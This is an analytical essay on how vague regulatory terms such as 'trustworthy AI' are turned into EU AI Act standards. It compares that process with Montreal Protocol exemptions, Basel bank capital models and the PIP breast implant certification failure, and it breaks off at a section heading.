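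The process rule can still be reasonable. Some people believe that everyone is entitled to have a human look at their case, even if the look lasts 50 seconds and changes nothing. For them, reviewing every claim is the purpose, so they could reasonably accept eight more errors a day, while people who care mainly about correct payments could not. A committee that chooses between the two sentences is siding with one of these groups, even if its members never discussed the disagreement.

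### What the European Commission means by checkable

The European Commission reviews the AI Act's standards before it lists them in the EU's Official Journal, the step that gives them legal effect. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked how it would do this. In its reply, the European Commission pointed to a checklist that it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Three of the criteria come close to a definition of "checkable":

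- The standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that people can verify compliance objectively.
- Its requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company.

"Competent staff review claims carefully" fails all three criteria. "The system shows a confidence score with each decision and sorts the claims by it" does much better, because any laboratory can check whether the product does this. But in the example, the reviewers' success depends heavily on whether they have 50 seconds or 250, and the office's staffing budget determines that time. A standard that follows the third criterion strictly can require a good screen for reviewers, but it cannot require enough reviewers. The product standard will not fill this gap, though the Act's separate duties for organisations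 that use AI systems may.

The third criterion also has exceptions. The Act requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a property of a company, and the Commission asked for a standard on it. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and rejected it, partly because of "foundational differences" over what "risk" means. The standard had seemed suitable because both texts use the word.

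The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), an older procedure for standards of all kinds, describes further faults. One is claiming to cover a legal requirement but providing only a method of assessment, "not the result to be achieved". Another is giving companies a choice the legislator did not give them. The Commission normally refuses to list a standard with a serious fault. It can instead list the standard with a notice identifying the legal requirements it fails to satisfy, and companies then get no legal benefit for those requirements.

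These criteria are difficult to reconcile with the advice of the AI specialists. Bisconti and Galisai want general standards without numerical limits, and *Lost in Vagueness* would let providers choose their own limits. Drafters could try to satisfy everyone by requiring providers to set a threshold through a fixed procedure and record their reasons. An auditor could check that a provider had done so, but the requirement would then apply to the process instead of the outcome, and two providers could follow the same procedure and set very different thresholds. This problem has already come up in practice. In February 2025, about a dozen officials compared all the draft AI standards with the checklist, and the European Commission reported that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main issues.

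### Words that resist translation

Schiff argues that contested concepts such as fairness and well-being are hard to translate into technical requirements, and supports this with other research and examples. Schiff also sorted the 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, by sector, topic, type and issuing body. Some entries were successive versions of the same standard. The sorting shows how crowded the field is, but not whether a standard captures fairness well.

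One survey that Schiff cites distinguishes 23 forms of bias. "Transparency" can mean documenting where the training data came from, publishing audits, explaining individual decisions, or just telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Committees that try to cover all of this tend to produce guidance too abstract to follow, while those that pick a few items produce a checklist that a company can complete without helping the people affected.

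Schiff suggests using numbers where they fit, as with carbon emissions, and structured assessments where they don't, as with environmental justice. Which concepts belong in which group is left to future research. The suggestion is sensible, but an assessment still needs a threshold. If the welfare office carried out a thorough assessment, consulted claimants, and recorded that 22 decisions a day were still wrong, somebody would have to decide whether 22 was too many.

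## Why might leaving the meaning to others help safety, and why might it hurt?

A parliament, a committee of engineers or the company that sells an AI system could decide how many wrong benefit decisions by the system are too many. Scholars disagree about whether people end up safer when politicians leave such decisions to someone else. Most of the evidence comes from older fields, such as employment law, banking and environmental treaties, where enough time has passed to see the results.

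### The case for leaving words open

The simplest argument for vague terms is that governments would not agree without them. *On the meaning(s) of norms* (Linsenmaier, Schmidt and Spandler, 2021) reviews research showing that precise rules can put governments off joining an agreement. In one study it cites, governments were more likely to attach reservations (statements that they do not accept part of a treaty) to human rights treaty provisions that created precise obligations. An open text can also prepare the way for binding law, as non-binding principles on data protection did in the EU. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* (Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen) gives the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 without legal force. Two binding treaties on the same rights took effect in 1976.

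Critics reply that the parties may have agreed only on a phrase. In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, but not how it applies. Western governments held that the right of self-defence extends to cyberattacks, and China opposed this. According to Linsenmaier and colleagues, disagreements like this kept the 2017 group from producing a report. The talks resumed in 2019, and a defender of open wording could say that the 2013 sentence at least gave governments something to argue about. That defence depends on having time to argue. Human rights campaigners waited 28 years for the binding treaties, but AI companies release new models every few months.

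People who work with a technology also tend to know more about it than diplomats do. Even regulators who distrust an industry may concede this. The Basel Committee is an international group of central banks and supervisors. Its summary of banking reforms, *Finalising Basel III* (2017), accepts that banks' own models should measure risk more accurately than supervisors' formulas, although the reforms restrict those models. But understanding a risk does not give anyone the right to decide how much of it other people should bear. The usual answer is to let experts estimate the risk and politicians decide how much to accept.

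Another argument for leaving terms vague is that their requirements can change with the technology, as with the Geneva Protocol. But the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s, deals with the gaps that parties leave. When something unforeseen happens, a lot depends on who has the right to decide, and whoever has that right will often decide in their own favour.

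Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who study regulation in the EU, describe a more organised way to keep rules open, which they call experimentalist governance. Governments and other participants agree on broad goals and on provisional ways to measure progress. Regulators or companies then pursue the goals as they see fit, but must report their results for their peers to compare. Everyone then revises the goals and measures in light of the comparison. Under this system, each welfare office could design its own human oversight, but it would have to report how many wrong decisions it still made. An office with poor results would have to explain them or copy a better office.

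*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends something similar for AI. It criticises the EU for drafting rules as if AI developed predictably, and proposes modular rules, real-time monitoring and several kinds of event that would trigger a revision. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues the opposite, that the law must not chase technology however fast it moves. One of its reasons is that constant revision gives lobbyists repeated opportunities for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Experimentalists can answer that lobbying is harder when everyone can compare the results, but this works only if companies report honestly, and those with the worst results have the most reason not to.

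Linsenmaier and colleagues go further than the other defenders of open wording and argue that several readings of a norm can be good in themselves. In their view, a norm has no true meaning apart from the ways people use it, and adding detail only creates more words to interpret. People hold different ideas of what is good and just, so imposing a single reading suppresses some of them. Linsenmaier and colleagues have some sympathy for practical bargains that leave the disagreement unresolved. The UN and the African Union, for instance, never settled which of them should lead in African conflicts but still set up a joint peacekeeping mission in Darfur.

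Wendell Wallach and colleagues note that the Beijing AI Principles resemble other countries' principles but refer to "harmony" where others refer to "human rights". They write that this difference may cause no trouble inside one country but can cause confusion and disputes once companies sell their systems abroad. Allowing different readings may also be no benefit to a person harmed by the local one. Linsenmaier and colleagues accept that human dignity and harm set limits, and they reject the American government's attempt to redefine torture during its "war on terror". But that attempt also shows that such limits achieve little when nobody can enforce them against a powerful government. The argument for allowing different readings seems strongest for words like "human-centric", which concern how people want to live, and weakest for whether an operator can shut down a dangerous system.

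### When companies' procedures become the meaning of the law

The best-developed argument against leaving terms vague comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not define discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded. *Organizations and Law*, a podcast page from Talking About Organizations, traces this work to two articles from 1992 and 1999.

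By Edelman's account, employers responded to the law by setting up grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. These spread among organisations because they showed effort. Lawyers and judges then began to infer from the mere existence of the procedures that an employer did not discriminate. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes from within the organisations it regulates.

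Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over the period. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power, and when the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this deference official when it ruled that, in some harassment cases, an employer can defend itself by showing that it had a reasonable complaints procedure and that the employee unreasonably failed to use it.

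The opinions show how judges reasoned, but not how many of the employers discriminated. Judges would be right to give employers some credit for procedures that work, and some do seem to work. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making a particular person or committee responsible for the results did much more. The danger Edelman's theory describes is that judges give credit for a procedure without asking whether it works. "Trustworthy" AI is at least as hard to observe directly as a fair workplace, so regulators could easily make the same mistake with a company's risk committee or oversight policy.

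A related objection is that those who bear the cost of a rule should not write it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A strict rule costs each company a lot and benefits each member of the public only a little, so companies attend the meetings and the public does not. Wendell Wallach and colleagues, who favour soft law, also worry about civil society's limited role in writing standards, and the membership of AI standards committees gives some grounds for this. The usual reply is that companies' interests seldom align. A company with a safer product gains from a rule its competitors cannot meet, though this helps only when a company already has such a product.

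Even an honest committee would not satisfy people who object on democratic grounds. John Locke wrote in 1689 that a legislature holds its power from the people and therefore cannot hand lawmaking to anyone else. *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats*, an article by Texas Policy Research, which wants legislators to take the lead, applies a similar argument to AI. When judges decide whether a company used AI responsibly, they tend to rely on professional guidance, which then becomes binding even though nobody voted for it.

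Judges have long consulted professional practice, but they do not have to accept it. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings, and their owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, rejecting the tug companies' own interpretation of "seaworthy." He wrote that an entire trade can lag behind in adopting a precaution, and that the courts must finally decide what the law requires.

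### Who can reject an interpretation?

This suggests a position between the two camps, in which letting others interpret a vague term is safe only if someone else can reject their interpretation. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a version of this in 1982, called "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes its own safety rules, because it knows its own operations. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and can punish the company for breaking them.

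A regulator can't refuse something it doesn't understand. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) cites a theoretical argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a crude rule can be better than a sophisticated one that the authorities have trouble enforcing. For example, a regulator can easily check whether drivers obey a speed limit, but would struggle to check whether they drive at the ideal speed for the conditions.

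In AI, it is often unclear who has a veto. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes a field with many centres of decision-making, overlapping responsibilities, and no single body with the final say. A court or a market regulator may still hold a veto in its own area, but this has to be established case by case. Three older cases suggest what to look for.

### "Essential" uses under the Montreal Protocol

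The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which put out fires. By 1992 the member governments had agreed that rich countries would stop producing halons from 1994 and CFCs from 1996. Some users insisted that they had no substitute, so the members allowed exemptions for "essential" uses. A use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible. An exemption also requires that users have done what they can to limit emissions and that existing stocks are too small to meet the need.

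The definition itself uses many vague words, such as "feasible" and "functioning of society", but the members did not let companies interpret them alone. A company that wants an exemption must persuade its government to nominate the use. A technical committee then examines the nomination and makes a recommendation, and all the member governments decide at their annual meeting. An exemption for a CFC therefore allows a set number of tonnes for a particular use in a particular year.

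Many of the committees' experts came from companies that made or used the chemicals, which Stigler would have warned against. Yet in 1993 the members approved no halon production for essential uses in 1994, even though some users had called halons indispensable. The members found that alternatives existed for most applications and that recycled halon could cover the rest.

Asthma inhalers that contained CFCs, by contrast, received exemptions for about two decades while manufacturers developed replacements and tested them on patients. American regulators ended sales of the most common type after 2008, and many patients paid more because the cheap generic versions disappeared. The experts could establish when a replacement worked, but making patients bear the extra cost was a political choice.

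The same governments were more lenient about methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers of strawberries and tomatoes injected into the soil. Its exemption covers "critical" uses, and an applicant has to show that losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption". For 2005, the first year of the ban in rich countries, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. By 2016 the figure was below 1%. Governments applied "critical" more strictly as alternatives improved, but this took more than a decade, during which farmers kept using a chemical that destroys ozone.

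Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Charles Sabel present the Protocol as an example of experimentalist governance in *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014). The Protocol worked. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals, and the scientific assessment of 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The procedure for exemptions explains only part of this success. The Protocol had other advantages, few of which exist for AI. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, a fund paid poorer countries' costs, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the atmosphere without relying on governments' reports.

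### Banks that measured their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, so that losses do not fall on depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital, so somebody has to decide how risky each loan is. The Basel Committee's agreements on this are not legally binding, but its members write them into national law. Under the first agreement, of 1988, supervisors sorted loans into a few broad categories. In 1996 banks gained permission to use their own models for trading positions, and Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this to ordinary loans. Supervisors had to approve each model and, on paper, could refuse.

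The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports a test in which 17 large banks in nine countries ran the same imaginary trading portfolios through their own models in June 2013. For the portfolio that combined all the test positions, the models implied capital requirements of between €6.3 million and €19.7 million, so one bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another for the same risk. The range did not change when the Committee removed differences in the multipliers that national supervisors apply to the results. Most of the variation came from choices that the rules left to the banks, such as how many years of past prices to use.

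The result is less alarming in some respects than it looks, because the portfolios were hypothetical and the Basel Committee warned against inferring actual differences from them. The Committee also considers some variety desirable, because banks that all use one model could make the same mistake at the same time. For ordinary loans, the Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) drew on data from more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation reflected real differences in what the banks owned. Banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, by enough that an outlier reporting capital of 10% might have had 8% or 12% by a common measure.

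None of this shows which banks were right, or whether they erred in their own favour. Behn and colleagues tested the second question with German data. After 2007, German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a company could borrow from one bank whose risk estimate determined its capital requirement and from another whose estimate did not yet affect its requirement. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates that determined capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower, which reduced the required capital by about 12.5 to 17.5% for a typical borrower.

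Interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, so the banks seem to have known about the risk and charged for it. The gap was wider at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues roughly estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the requirement had followed actual defaults.

This could happen without anyone falsifying a figure. The estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when their loans moved to the new system, and the underestimation was worst for loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it. Supervisors had trouble noticing the underestimation because many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters. The large banks that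 could afford such models also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller banks that used the standard method. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of the extra lending against the weaker protection, so their study does not show whether the reform did more harm than good.

Investors had too little information to correct the supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found banks' public disclosures too poor for outsiders to tell how much of the variation in risk-weighted assets reflected actual risk. Supervisors also typically kept secret any corrections they imposed on individual banks.

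In 2017 the Committee removed some of this discretion. It stopped banks from using their own models for certain risks and set an "output floor" for the rest. If the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own models may not bring the total below €72.5 billion. It matters that banks do not control the standard method. In the 2013 exercise, one type of complex position already had a floor, but banks calculated it from their own estimates, and it varied more than any of the model results it was supposed to limit.

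The floor has since run into political trouble. American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan for carrying out the reforms and published new proposals in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which welcomed the change. The proposals do not apply the 72.5% floor to trading risks for which banks may still use their own models, according to *Basel III*, a guide by the consultancy Forvis Mazars. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, describes the difficult decisions this leaves for the EU. By November, Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, had compared European reform options and found that making temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033. The comparisons between banks have fared better, and the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) has published another round, which includes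 how far the capital results for identical portfolios differ.

### The certified breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. EU law required in general terms that medical devices be safe, and implant manufacturers had to get a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out checks. PIP chose and paid its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland. From 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. It sold them to at least 300,000 women around the world.

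TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system but did not test the implants or look at the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British expert review in 2012 found that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

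PIP had promised to use a specific gel and lied about it, so a more precise definition of "safe" would not have stopped it. The law was unclear about how closely the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had to check. It said that notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits, and TÜV Rheinland took this as permission not to. TÜV Rheinland was also deciding how strictly to inspect its own customer. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence of a problem. An inspector who never looks at the product is unlikely to find such evidence. French courts have since found TÜV Rheinland negligent, while Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim.

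An EU regulation adopted in 2017 replaced the "may" with a requirement that notified bodies make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product or its production. These visits cost the notified bodies money and annoy their customers, so they would probably not have imposed the requirement on themselves. Legislators imposed it only after a scandal. AI auditors can currently choose what they inspect, much as notified bodies could before the regulation.

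### Four questions for AI

These cases suggest four questions to ask whenever a government leaves a word about AI for someone else to interpret.

1. **Did the requirement become more specific?** There should be something that a company can fail, as there was when the Montreal members turned "essential" into tonnes per year. A precise number is not enough, since the banks' capital figures were exact to the euro and still not comparable.
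2. **Did it ever bind its own author against interest?** Look for a product that somebody delayed, a sale they lost or an exemption they did not get. The halon users lost theirs. If an interpretation has never cost its author anything, the author may simply have described what it was going to do anyway.
3. **Can outsiders see the evidence?** Somebody without a stake in the answer should be able to check it, preferably by a method that the company does not control. A published summary helps little if, like the banks' disclosures, it doesn't let readers separate real differences from differences in method.
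4. **Did harm fall, or did only the paperwork grow?** This needs a measure of harm that does not depend on the company's own reports, such as ozone in the atmosphere, loans in default or ruptured implants.

The last question is the hardest to answer for AI. Many of the requirements are only a few years old or not yet in force, and some are meant to prevent disasters that have never happened, so there may be no harm to count even if the requirements are useless. A low number of recorded incidents could also mean that nobody is recording them. We therefore have to judge such requirements mostly by the other three questions, although a company could do well on all three and still be guarding against the wrong danger.

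## How did Europe turn "trustworthy" into product rules?

By the time the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, a company that wanted to build "trustworthy" AI could choose from at least three official definitions. These overlap a good deal, but a system can meet one and fail another.

### Three definitions

The EU expert group that dropped its red lines presented its definition of trustworthy AI in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and a system needs all three qualities. The group also set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability.

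The international standards bodies ISO and IEC chose a much shorter definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" (ISO/IEC, 2022). An advisory group of their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, arrived at the wording by collecting contributions on the subject and looking for what they had in common. The definition fits almost any system, but it requires nothing in particular until somebody decides who the stakeholders are and what they expect. It also sets no threshold, and the overview of AI trustworthiness from the IEC (2020) explicitly leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope.

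The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the rest. It expects organisations to balance the characteristics according to how the system is used, and lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

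Suppose the supplier of the welfare office's system promises that at most 5% of its decisions will be wrong. The office and a claimants' association accept that figure and expect nothing else, and a laboratory confirms that the system meets it. The system is then trustworthy by the ISO/IEC definition. But suppose national law allows only officials to refuse benefits, and the office lets the system refuse claims by itself. The system is then unlawful, so it fails the EU group's definition. It could still do well on NIST's seven characteristics, which do not include legality, although NIST tells organisations elsewhere in the framework to know their legal duties.

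Suppose a rival supplier promises an error rate of 1%, but tests find 2%. Claimants would be better off with the rival's system, and it might satisfy both the EU group and NIST. But it fails the ISO/IEC definition, because it does not do what people were told to expect. A supplier can therefore become more trustworthy under that definition by promising less.

### From seven requirements to eight articles

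*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) reports that when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its explanatory memorandum named the guidelines as an inspiration for the Act's requirements. The European Parliament wanted to go further and add to the law "general principles applicable to all AI systems" taken directly from the seven requirements. In the final Act, the group's principles appear only in the preamble, which creates no duties.

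Most of the binding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, and Article 17 requires its provider to run a quality management system, a documented way of organising a company so that its products meet the rules.

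The table matches the group's requirements with the closest articles, but the matches are approximate. The last column draws on *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief in which scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre advised the people writing the standards.

| Expert group's requirement | Closest duty for high-risk systems | What the Joint Research Centre wanted standards to contain |
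|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Rules for choosing and testing oversight measures |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Criteria for choosing measures and thresholds, and conditions for tests |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Methods for checking that data are representative, correct and complete |
| Transparency | Article 13 | The information that users of the system must receive |
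| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own, though Article 10 covers bias in data | Ways to deal with unwanted bias in datasets |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None, only voluntary codes | Nothing specific |
| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17 | A minimum set of events to log, and a quality management system for the product's whole life |

Fairness and wellbeing lost the most when Europe turned "trustworthy" into product rules. The Act deals with fairness for high-risk systems largely through the quality of their data, but a recruitment tool can learn from representative data and still be unfair. For example, if its developer trained it to predict whom past managers promoted, it will also learn those managers' preferences.

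The Act lists promoting "trustworthy" AI among its purposes but never defines the word. Instead, it requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, "acceptable" remaining risks and "sufficiently representative" data. These terms are still vague, but they are more useful to an engineer, who at least knows to measure accuracy. The legislators split "trustworthy" into properties and left most of the measures and thresholds to others.

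### The product safety route

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Manufacturers check their products, or have a notified body check them, and then attach the CE mark that allows them to sell across the EU. The method was designed for physical products, and Gornet and Maxwell point out that nobody had used it to show compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act.

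Gornet and Maxwell argue that technical standards cannot settle whether someone has violated a right, because that depends heavily on context and is a question for a judge. A standards committee can tell a company to measure how much more often its recruitment tool rejects women than men. But an employer can sometimes justify such a gap, for instance when a job requires physical strength, and no committee can decide that in advance for every job. Gornet and Maxwell still think standards can spread good practice. They seem right that the final judgement belongs to a judge, but a judge would struggle to reach one without the measurements that a standard can require. A company that follows every AI standard can still lose a discrimination case, because discrimination law applies separately.

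In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- logging
- transparency for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

The list includes neither "trustworthiness" nor fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell explain that the Commission treated trustworthiness as a theme running through every standard. The job went to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021 and whose membership is controversial. JTC 21 also pursued some subjects of its own, including a standard on how to characterise AI trustworthiness and another on the skills of professional AI ethicists. According to the Joint Research Centre, by 2024 the committee's overview included 37 standardisation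 activities in support of the Act. The Centre expected a small number of them to contain most of the general requirements.

The verbs in a standard have legal importance. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, and that the drafters label each part "normative" or "informative". An annex matches the clauses to articles of the law. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the legal protection the standard offers and exposes companies to more litigation.

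### Presumption of conformity

That protection is called the presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains to companies that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must disprove conformity.

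Suppose an authority suspects that a recruitment tool is not accurate enough. If there is no listed standard, the provider has to explain why its own tests and error limit satisfy Article 15. If the provider followed a listed standard on accuracy, it can point to that standard, and the authority has to show that the tool falls short anyway. The authority must find the evidence itself, often from a company that knows the product far better.

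Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* notes that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". But a standard has no legal effect until the Commission lists it, so the Commission can refuse an interpretation, though it cannot rewrite the technical content. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

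Companies may ignore the standards and prove compliance in another way, but Gornet and Maxwell consider this difficult or impossible in practice for a company that wants to stay competitive. Following the relevant harmonised standards also lets a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, assess its own product. If the provider has not applied them, or the committee has not finished them, an outside examiner called a notified body must assess the product.

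### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The quickest way to get a European standard is often to adopt an international one. Gornet and Maxwell report that about a third of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from the IEC, and international standards take precedence unless they cannot meet the Commission's request. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, seemed to be what Article 17 required, and companies could already buy it and train staff on it.

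According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because it and the Act differ over "risk" and their management systems have different overall objectives.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation assesses against its own objectives. The effect can be positive, as when a new product sells better than planned. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it is concerned with harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre had described the same mismatch across international AI standards, which tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act is meant to protect individuals.

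The two definitions can lead a company to opposite decisions. Suppose its recruitment tool wrongly rejects one in ten qualified applicants over 55. The applicants never find out why, so few complain and hardly any sue. A company that considers only threats to its own objectives might record a small legal risk, buy insurance and leave the tool unchanged. Under the Act, the applicants' losses count whether or not they cost the company anything, and insurance doesn't reduce those losses. The company has to fix the tool or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

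The contrast is less complete in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals and society. A conscientious company would therefore notice the older applicants. But it has more freedom under the standard to decide what to do about them, because it sets the objectives of its own management system, whereas the objective of the system in Article 17 is compliance with the Act.

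The rejection seems justified, and it is a clear example of an authority refusing to accept an industry's existing interpretation. As a result, JTC 21 had to write a new standard, and companies that had invested in ISO/IEC 42001 could not use it to claim the presumption of conformity. Their investment kept some value, because the Joint Research Centre thought some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses were worth reusing, and the European draft includes an annex showing how the two documents correspond.

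### The review of February 2025

The European Commission reviewed JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, two months before the committee's first deadline. It told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

Standards that don't fit together could leave a serious gap. In the recruitment example, the risk management standard should lead the provider to identify bias against older applicants. The data standard should then make the provider look for that bias in its records, and the accuracy standard should make it measure errors separately by age. If the committee's working groups write these standards without coordinating, a provider can satisfy each standard and still never test the tool on anyone over 55.

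The right level of detail is also hard to find. The Joint Research Centre had warned that a document containing only recommendations could not support the presumption of conformity, and that a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". It did not ask for fixed numbers either. For accuracy, for example, it wanted providers to show that the thresholds they chose were appropriate and effective.

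The Commission hoped that reviewing drafts early would prevent late revisions. Standards for other products had often gone back for revision after outside consultants found faults late in the process. The Commission's officials gave the committee a clearer idea of what they wanted, but with two months left, the committee had little chance of acting on it in time.

### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

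CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the European Commission replaced its request with one based on the final text of the Act and set a deadline of August 2025, which the two bodies also missed. On 30 October they announced measures to speed up the work (Prickett, *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*). Companies still had no standard to follow, and the duties for most high-risk systems were to apply nine months later, from 2 August 2026.

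In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the starting date depend on the standards. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from a trade body for leasing companies, the duties would have started after a transition period once the standards or similar specifications were in place, and for the listed uses no later than 2 December 2027. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, records. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets them:

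| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. The fixed dates give companies the longest delay that the Commission's proposal would have allowed for the listed uses, even if the standards are ready sooner. But they also prevent companies with experts on the committee from postponing their own legal duties by drafting slowly, as the proposal would have allowed. If the committee is slow now, those companies will have duties but no standards to follow, so they have a good reason to hurry.

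The legislators blamed the postponement on late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. They wanted to ease compliance without reducing protection, but Articles 9 to 15 will not protect applicants whom a high-risk tool rejects before December 2027.

Some of the effects could last longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same "type and model" afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. "Type and model" is another vague term. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, published before the postponement, describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The provider calls it the same system, but many of the doctors disagree.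 The paper argues that the Act has no internal test for when two systems at a given time count as the same, and largely leaves the matter to sector rules and harmonisation instruments.

The legislators also loosened the Act's training duty, which had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the amendment, companies only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge. If employees learned nothing from a course, their company could have failed the old duty, but it can probably satisfy the new one by showing that it held the course.

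### The first listed standard

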